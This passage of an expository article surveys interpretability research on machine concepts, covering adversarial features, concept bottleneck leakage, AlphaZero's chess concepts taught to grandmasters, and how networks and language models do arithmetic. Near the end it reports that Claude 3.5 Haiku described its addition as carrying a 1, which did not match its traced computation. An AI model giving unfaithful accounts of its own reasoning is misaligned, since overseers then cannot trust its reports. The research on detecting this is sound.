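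Whether these patterns count as "machine concepts" is therefore unsettled. They do in the loose sense, because a network sorts cases by them. But the experiment measures their joint effect and doesn't isolate any single pattern that a researcher could describe or teach.

### What later work found

Some of the patterns may be less alien than they first seemed. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, human concepts mismatch these features more than they omit them, because the network and a person both use whiskers, but the network relies on a much smaller part of them.

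Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They argue that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. They conclude that non-robust features are not real features in this sense.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed re-examination, repeats the relabelling experiment and gets 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with a fixed rule. The second figure is ten points below the original but still far above guessing.

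Crawford and colleagues then tested whether the attacks exploited bugs, which are flaws in one network, or features, which are patterns that other networks also use. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial alteration changed the copies' answers. A score of 1 means that the copies' answers differed as much between the original and altered pictures as between ordinary photographs of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the alteration exploits a bug. When each colour value could change by up to 3/255 of its range, about 40% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Weak attacks therefore often exploit bugs, while stronger ones almost always change patterns that all the copies rely on. The copies classify these pictures similarly to one another but differently from people,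 which counts against the view that models and people will converge on the same concepts.

They also tried a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. It removed many of the bugs, but altering the predictive patterns took no larger a change than before (an average of 0.38 in both cases, compared with 1.61 for a network trained on adversarial examples). This supports the original team's prediction that fixing bugs would not be enough. Training on adversarial examples helped, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 94.1% to 87.8%.

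One of the 2019 results has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. In the replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under weak attacks but only 2.0% under stronger ones. A network trained directly on adversarial examples kept 61.6% under the stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the supposedly robust set still used non-robust features. Removing everything people can't see from the training pictures has proved very difficult, possibly because the visible features are partly made of the invisible ones.

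### Models that must go through a list

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predict a score for each concept on a human-written list, then predict the answer from those scores alone. An expert can correct a wrong score, which updates the answer. If the list lacks something the task needs, accuracy should fall, so the omission would at least be noticeable.

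A concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests, because it can be any number between 0 and 1. Mahinpei and colleagues examined this problem, known as *leakage*, in 2021. Suppose a model must tell zebras from tigers using only the concept "striped". Both animals are striped, but if the model scores zebras slightly above 0.95 and tigers slightly below, it can still separate them by computing 100 × (*s* − 0.95), where *s* is the score and a positive result means "zebra".

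| Photograph | "Striped" score *s* | 100 × (*s* − 0.95) | Answer | Answer with *s* rounded to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra A | 0.98 | +3 | zebra | zebra |
| Zebra B | 0.97 | +2 | zebra | zebra |
| Tiger A | 0.93 | −2 | tiger | zebra |
| Tiger B | 0.92 | −3 | tiger | zebra |

Every answer is right, and so is every concept prediction, since all four animals are striped. The explanation for Tiger B would read "striped: 92%, therefore tiger". But the answer depended on something else, perhaps the colour orange, which the model encoded in the second decimal place of the "striped" score. If an expert saw the 0.92 and corrected it to 1, the model's answer would change from tiger to zebra.

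Training can easily produce this. A common method adds a penalty for wrong answers to a penalty for inexact concept scores. A model that could not tell the animals apart would have an average answer penalty of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The scores in the table reduce this to about 0.09 while introducing an average squared error of 0.003 in the concept scores.

Leakage also makes the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues unreliable. If the original model is always right, the one-word list "striped" gets a perfect completeness score of 1 when the concept scores are graded and 0 when they are rounded. Rounding stops this leak, but the model then does no better than chance. Some designers instead add an open side channel that lets other information reach the answer, which improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret. Neither remedy shows which concept is missing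 from the list.

### Looking for the missing concept

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a missing concept in the relations between the known ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The traveller doesn't expect this because they lack the concept of depth.

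To find such cases, they train a bottleneck model, which gives a direction for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder, which supplies unlabelled features from the same activations. Two known concepts and one feature are *frustrated* when

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂),

where *Z* is the similarity between the two concepts and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are their similarities to the feature. If all three similarities are −0.4, *Z* is negative but *S*₁ × *S*₂ is +0.16, so the three are frustrated. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest such product over all the features, ignoring its sign.

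Parisini and colleagues define the similarity of two directions relative to a task. They train an ordinary classifier and measure how fast its output changes along each direction, as TCAV does. Two directions are similar if they tend to push the output the same way for the same inputs, with most weight on inputs the classifier is unsure about. They simulated a round Earth and a flat Earth 50 times each. The similarity score was reliably higher for the round Earth, while a score based on ordinary angles between directions did not distinguish the two.

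They also generated 600 artificial datasets, controlling how the known and missing concepts were related. Frustration made bottleneck models less accurate on both the task and the concepts. For an unrestricted classifier, the task was no harder under frustration than when the missing concept reinforced the known ones.

The tests on real data provide weaker evidence. One test was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and intensity of feeling as the missing one. The other was telling gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both, adding the third concept lowered the frustration between the other two, but the effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.0488). The researchers had also chosen trios they knew were frustrated. They have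 shown that the score responds when a known concept is left out, but they have not yet used it to discover a missing concept.

A high score doesn't prove that a concept is missing either. Three quantities can each have a correlation of −0.4 with the other two without contradiction, so the "frustration" comes from what people expected of them. A missing concept unrelated to the known ones would produce no conflict to detect, no matter how much the answer depended on it.

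Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, instead look for finer concepts within the known ones. They start with a type of model that represents each concept by a vector rather than a single score, because a vector can hold far more extra information. For example, a model trained only on the label "contains vegetables" may represent onions and carrots differently within the vector for that label.

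Hill and colleagues' method, *concept splitting*, collects a concept's vectors from the training images and splits them by whether the model predicts the concept in the image. It trains a sparse autoencoder on each group and treats every feature as a possible sub-concept. It then labels the images that activate each feature with that sub-concept, and trains a second model on the old and new labels together. Hill and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including computer-generated kitchens whose exact contents they knew, and in a user study. They report that it found understandable sub-concepts missing from the original labels, and that correcting these by hand improved the new model's accuracy.

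This turns some of the hidden information into concepts that an expert can inspect. It suits concepts that divide an existing one, as "onions" divides "vegetables". A concept that applies across several existing ones, such as the colour of the plate, could be split into pieces under each of them. A person also has to name each sub-concept from the training images that activate it most strongly, and may choose the wrong name.

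## AlphaZero's chess concepts, known and new

The image classifiers discussed so far learned from photographs that people had labelled, which may be why some of their neurons match human categories. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess without human examples, starting with only the rules and improving by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none.

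AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes in a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and predicts the game's result. The search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, then chooses a line of play. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win.

Researchers first looked in this system for concepts that chess players already have, and then for concepts that players lack.

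### Human concepts in a self-taught player

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes to detect human chess concepts in the network. In the 2021 preprint of the same title, they wrote that earlier findings of human concepts might not extend to other systems, because the networks studied had learned from human data and none of them outperformed people. AlphaZero learned without human data and does outperform people.

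The researchers treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. "Bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. "Mobility", which compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move, takes a range of values. Stockfish 8's programmers had already written some of these functions into its code, and the researchers wrote another 116. A computer could use the functions to label any position, so nobody had to collect examples by hand, as they would have with TCAV.

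McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions to predict the concept's value from one layer's activations, then tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in its million training steps. The results show which concepts a probe can predict, at which layers, and from what point in training.

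Probes trained on the raw board and on an untrained network served as baselines. For many concepts, probes scored low on both and much higher on the trained network, so training had made the information easier for a probe to read. The scores often stayed low until about training step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten of its twenty layers and then levelled off.

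McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from human concepts alone. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the pieces' relative values approached the ones beginners learn. With broader concepts, material (the total value of the pieces) mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described a similar order after studying games between the saved copies, before seeing the other results. The copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games. He thought it won by evaluating material better, and that the next copy's main advantage was in evaluating king safety.

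Kramnik's judgement is useful support because the probes themselves show only correlation, as the paper acknowledges.

Models can learn the same things and still play differently. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured a different reply that many players consider just as good. Some of what a model learns may therefore be due to chance in a single training run.

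### Where the human concepts stop fitting

Some concepts became harder to detect as AlphaZero improved. Probes for Stockfish's "threats" score became more accurate at first, then less accurate. After training step 100,000, "material" became less predictable from the later layers. Probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and the score had almost no weight in predicting the evaluation.

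The errors for Stockfish's total score, its overall judgement of who is ahead, showed a clearer pattern. Among the largest errors, McGrath and colleagues found 12 where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all of them Black's queen could be captured during an exchange of pieces. They suspect this is because the two programs search differently. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its scoring function doesn't need to anticipate the outcome, whereas AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through, so its network has to look ahead a little. If so, the two programs' judgements of who is ahead don't quite match, because AlphaZero's includes some of what is about to happen. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network of Leela, another chess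 program, learns to look ahead, which makes this explanation more plausible.

In their 2022 paper, McGrath and colleagues also made a first attempt at finding units without a list of human concepts. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring parts in amounts that can't be negative. Some of the parts made sense to people, but most in the later layers remained unexplained. The probe scores also stop rising at around layer ten, so the human concepts seem to describe the first half of the network better than the second. McGrath and colleagues mention that the later layers may contain chess concepts nobody has named, or may mostly be turning an evaluation into a choice of move.

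*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined this stage in a chess network by measuring how much the moves favoured at each layer would increase or reduce various human concepts. From layer 11 onwards, most of these preferences changed smoothly, though interpreting some patterns would take more chess expertise.

The probes were tested only on positions from human games, so a difference that appears only in positions people rarely reach would have gone unnoticed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. If such a network passes a test for "king safety" on ordinary games, it may have learned only what safe kings usually look like in those games.

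*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses the probing approach to test for 172 concepts in Maia-2, a model that predicts moves for players of a chosen skill level. In 93.6% of a set of positions built around blunders, the low-skill predictions mishandled at least one concept that the high-skill predictions got right. This supports the relevance of human concepts, but finding one such concept per position is not a demanding test when there are 172 to choose from.

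### From a surprising move to a concept

Move 37, Kim's example from AlphaGo, surprised Lee Sedol and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as an exceptionally strong new idea. If there is a concept behind the move, it should apply to other positions too, and a player who learns the concept should play those positions better.

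Schut and colleagues, including Kim and McGrath, looked for concepts of this kind in AlphaZero. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant, and they test for it by checking whether one player can pass it on to another. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives further details of the players and positions.

The researchers began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself and kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and an earlier, slightly weaker version preferred different moves. AlphaZero learned whatever explains those differences late in training, when it was already very strong.

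In each position the search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the choice and that a direction *v* in the activations represents it. To find the direction, they solve

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line, and *T* is the number of moves compared. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. For a plan meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Each position contributes several rejected lines, which branch off at different moves.

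Taken literally, the formula has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. A working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and a layer has three numbers:

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |

The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives a gap of 1 in both rows. The vector (0.6, 0.2, 0) also works, with gaps of 1 and 1.4, but its numbers add up to 0.8 instead of 0.5. The method therefore picks the first vector, under which the chosen line is the one with more of whatever the first number measures.

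Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts people had already labelled. In the layer they relied on most, the inequalities held on new examples 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Adding a theme's vector to the activations could also improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the vectors affect play, and the 2022 probes could not provide such evidence.

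But that layer has 16,384 numbers, so a few dozen inequalities constrain the vector only loosely. Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers find more positions, called prototypes, that satisfy its inequalities. The student is the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers train the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and test it on the rest. For comparison, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

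In the reported results, students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers attribute the figure to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, so it does not mean that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows is unteachable.

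The second filter asks whether a concept is better described by AlphaZero's games than by human ones. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector as a weighted sum of *k* directions from each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

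novelty = min over β of ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ‖²,

where the *u*ʰ are directions from human games, the *u*ᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the weights. Suppose that in a layer of three numbers, human games vary along the first two and AlphaZero's along the first and third. The human directions can rebuild only the first part of the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), leaving an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's directions rebuild it exactly, so the novelty score is 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried.

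This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

Activations in the layer spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the positions were about equally varied. But the novelty score has two weaknesses. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from those games. The score is also based on the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears in actual games.

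### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

1. The players spent two hours choosing moves and writing down their reasoning, without help.
2. They spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles.
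3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They did not name the concepts or tell the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written reasoning was wrong.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
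|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The journal gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the reported gain matches 7 out of 16. If the score was 7 out of 16, the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some of the moves as "something new" or "not natural". They also found the positions very complicated.

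### A queen sacrificed for position

One concept involved a position where the player chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and White has the position the player wanted, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

The pawn's position matters several moves later. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White continues developing pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and the sacrifice leaves White better, but it loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

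After seeing the analysis, the player said the bishop move was clever because it provokes the pawn's advance. The player's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues argue that combining them is new, as is the kind of position in which AlphaZero does so. The concept is hard to define. In another puzzle for it, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn from in front of its own king, and the researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They tried to describe the concept through its statistical links to known ones and found connections to "space" and "recapture", but 29% of all pairs in their analysis were linked, so a link is weak evidence of what the concept is.

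*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) is more sceptical about novelty in chess. It argues that the existing vocabulary is roughly sufficient for any single chess position, whereas a single mathematical problem can require a concept that doesn't exist yet. Schut and colleagues could reply that describing a new idea in words will always make it sound like old ones. That is fair, but it also means that nobody can confirm the novelty by reading a description, so the case for it rests on the novelty score and the players' surprise.

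### How much the study shows

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no control group for its human players, although it did compare networks taught with prototypes to networks taught with random positions. Players who had just seen a dozen surprising solutions might look harder for surprising moves in the next set, whatever concept the puzzles shared. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that top players already search for such moves routinely. A second group of grandmasters, shown AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, would have let them test this directly.

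The study was also small. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven standard errors. But these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors. That is still some evidence of improvement. However, the player with the lowest first score gained the most, which would also happen if that score was partly bad luck. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

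One player apparently failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. The player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and early king safety than people do. The researchers suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or may take more examples to learn.

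The selection of concepts limits the conclusion further. The players saw only concepts that corresponded to a single direction, could be learned from examples by an earlier copy of AlphaZero, and had puzzles that passed further quality checks. This selection may have excluded the concepts most foreign to people. The 8 out of 13 is therefore a success rate for concepts already shown to be teachable to a network, and gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

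Matching AlphaZero's move is not always an improvement either. In one endgame, it made a pawn move that forced a draw. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so the system gives every drawn position the same value, however hard the position is to defend.

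### Why chess allows such a test

This method depends on several features of chess. Every game has a definite result, so researchers can check whether a surprising plan works by playing it out. Schut and colleagues did this, discarding puzzles in which AlphaZero's evaluation disagreed with the results of its own further games. Ratings based on results identify the strongest players, who are the most likely to know an idea already. Centuries of recorded games give a rough estimate of what people know, which the novelty score requires. AlphaZero's search also supplies pairs of chosen and rejected plans without human labeling.

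Medicine lacks most of these advantages of chess. If a model that grades retinal photographs used a sign that no doctor recognised, researchers could show doctors examples and measure whether their grades moved closer to the model's. But closer agreement might mean only that the doctors had learned to rely on a camera artefact, as the model did. To find out whether the sign was worth learning, researchers would have to follow patients for years. They would also have no archive of everything doctors already know, so they couldn't look up whether the sign was new.

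## How neural networks add numbers

Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas but could not state exactly what those ideas were. Researchers have got further with arithmetic, working out how some networks add and writing much of the method down as formulas. It differs from the column-by-column method schools teach, which carries a 1 when a column passes nine. A researcher who started from a list of familiar concepts would probably not have tested for the networks' method.

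### Adding by turning around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in the input, and its neurons process that information. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. People add modulo 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

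The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, the network also got nearly all the remaining sums right.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle. With a modulus of 7, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 would sit around a circle in steps of about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, the network would combine 257° and 206° to get 463°, a full turn plus 103°. An angle of 103° is two steps past zero, so the answer is 2.

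The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle: about (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. To get the coordinates of the sum, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2 on the circle.

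The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle between one number and the next. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network does this on several circles at once, with a different *w* for each, and adds the scores. For modulus 7, consecutive numbers might be one-seventh of a turn apart on one circle and two-sevenths apart on another.

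| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

On the first circle, the correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding the second circle, which puts different numbers next to the correct answer, increases the lead to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the lead on any single circle would be less than 0.002. The network relied on five circles.

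### Checking by removal

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting or replacing parts of the network and measuring its loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Deleting any one of the five circles' contributions from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five contributions cut the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the account left out were slightly harming performance. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy.

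This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. The formulas also revealed gradual learning that the test scores did not show. The network first memorised its training sums, and its performance on new sums stayed poor for thousands of passes before improving abruptly. The researchers deleted the five circles' contributions at each stage and found that the network had gradually come to depend on them while its performance on new sums was still poor.

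### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm and asked whether other networks would learn it too. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. The identities require multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, but in one version the researchers fixed the attention so that the network could not use it to do this. The network still learned to add, apparently by another method, which they called Pizza.

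Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 modulo 12. Their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each possible sum has a line like this, and the network finds the line closest to the midpoint. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre of the clock. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

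To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues compared each one's formula with the network's output scores. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only about Clock might have considered 75% a decent fit.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors the way 91 can be split into 7 and 13, but each circle still narrows the answer to a group of nearby candidates, and only the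 right answer is in every group.

A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the "Clock" and "Pizza" networks, the values entering the neurons formed the same filled disc, which is the pattern that adding the two points produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

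If this correction is right, researchers in 2023 correctly identified the circles in this tiny network but were wrong about how the network combines them. Deleting a circle would harm the network under either account, so that test could not have shown which account was right.

### Numbers as helices in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers below 100. They found patterns in GPT-J's activations that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers as the input number increased. They added a period of 100 to these, partly because people count in tens, along with a linear component for the number's size.

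A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is a step. The number 36 is at position 0 on the circle of 2, 1 on the circle of 5, 6 on the circle of 10 and 36 on the circle of 100, and it is 36 steps up the line. Describing it this way takes nine numbers, two coordinates for each circle and one for the line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. A curve built from powers of the number (*a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on) raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

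The researchers traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention moves the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm but acknowledge that they could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices, the same step that was later disputed in the small networks. On three of five other tasks, including division, the helix was also a poorer description than a general statistical summary of the same size. The evidence that these models represent numbers as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add them with the Clock algorithm.

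*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that repeating patterns of this kind are universal in language models' representations of numbers, although how cleanly the patterns separate depends on the training data and the model's design.

### Six months after August

Language models also represent the months as a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out what comes six months after August. They found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway round the circle.

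They showed this by copying part of the activations from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from questions whose answer was March could give 3 or 15, depending on the question, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

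In one layer, 28 neurons do much of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Different groups of them handle different circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 but not 12. Switching all 28 off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February. This conversion seems to cause many of the model's mistakes. When it got a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, copying the activations into a sum often revealed the correct total, in this case 30.

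The model does represent the months in a circle, and a probe can find it. A researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that the model answers the question by moving around the circle.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, adds 36 and 59. They extracted features from the model with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, used them to build a more readable stand-in for the model, and followed how the features affected one another. To label each arithmetic feature, they plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated it.

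Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had seen the feature only in reference lists might have wrongly labelled it "publication year".

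They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This method is correct and partly matches what they found, since the model does use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But they found no step that carries a 1 into the tens column, and the reply leaves out the estimate. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights to produce right answers.

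The reply is especially misleading because its arithmetic is right and easy to check. Even a wrong answer might not show that the reply is misleading, since a person who forgot to carry the 1 would get 85, and so would a model that estimated 89 instead of 92. The two methods should produce different errors on sums that involve no carrying, such as 31 + 42, where a bad estimate could still put the answer out by ten but there is no 1 to forget.

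The stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly, so it could have missed a carrying step. Some networks do carry. *Close enough?* (2026), which reviews work on arithmetic errors, describes an account of ten-digit addition in which wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise disturbs an internal carry signal. A probe for carrying might therefore succeed on long sums in one model but miss how another model adds two-digit numbers.

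### Unexpected but not beyond human understanding

Sines, remainders and rough estimates are all human concepts, and the periods of 2, 5 and 10 probably reflect the way people write numbers, so none of these methods is a good example of Kim's M minus H. It is surprising, though, that networks use these concepts to add. A list of concepts drawn from how children learn addition would have left them out, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the explanation once someone has found it.

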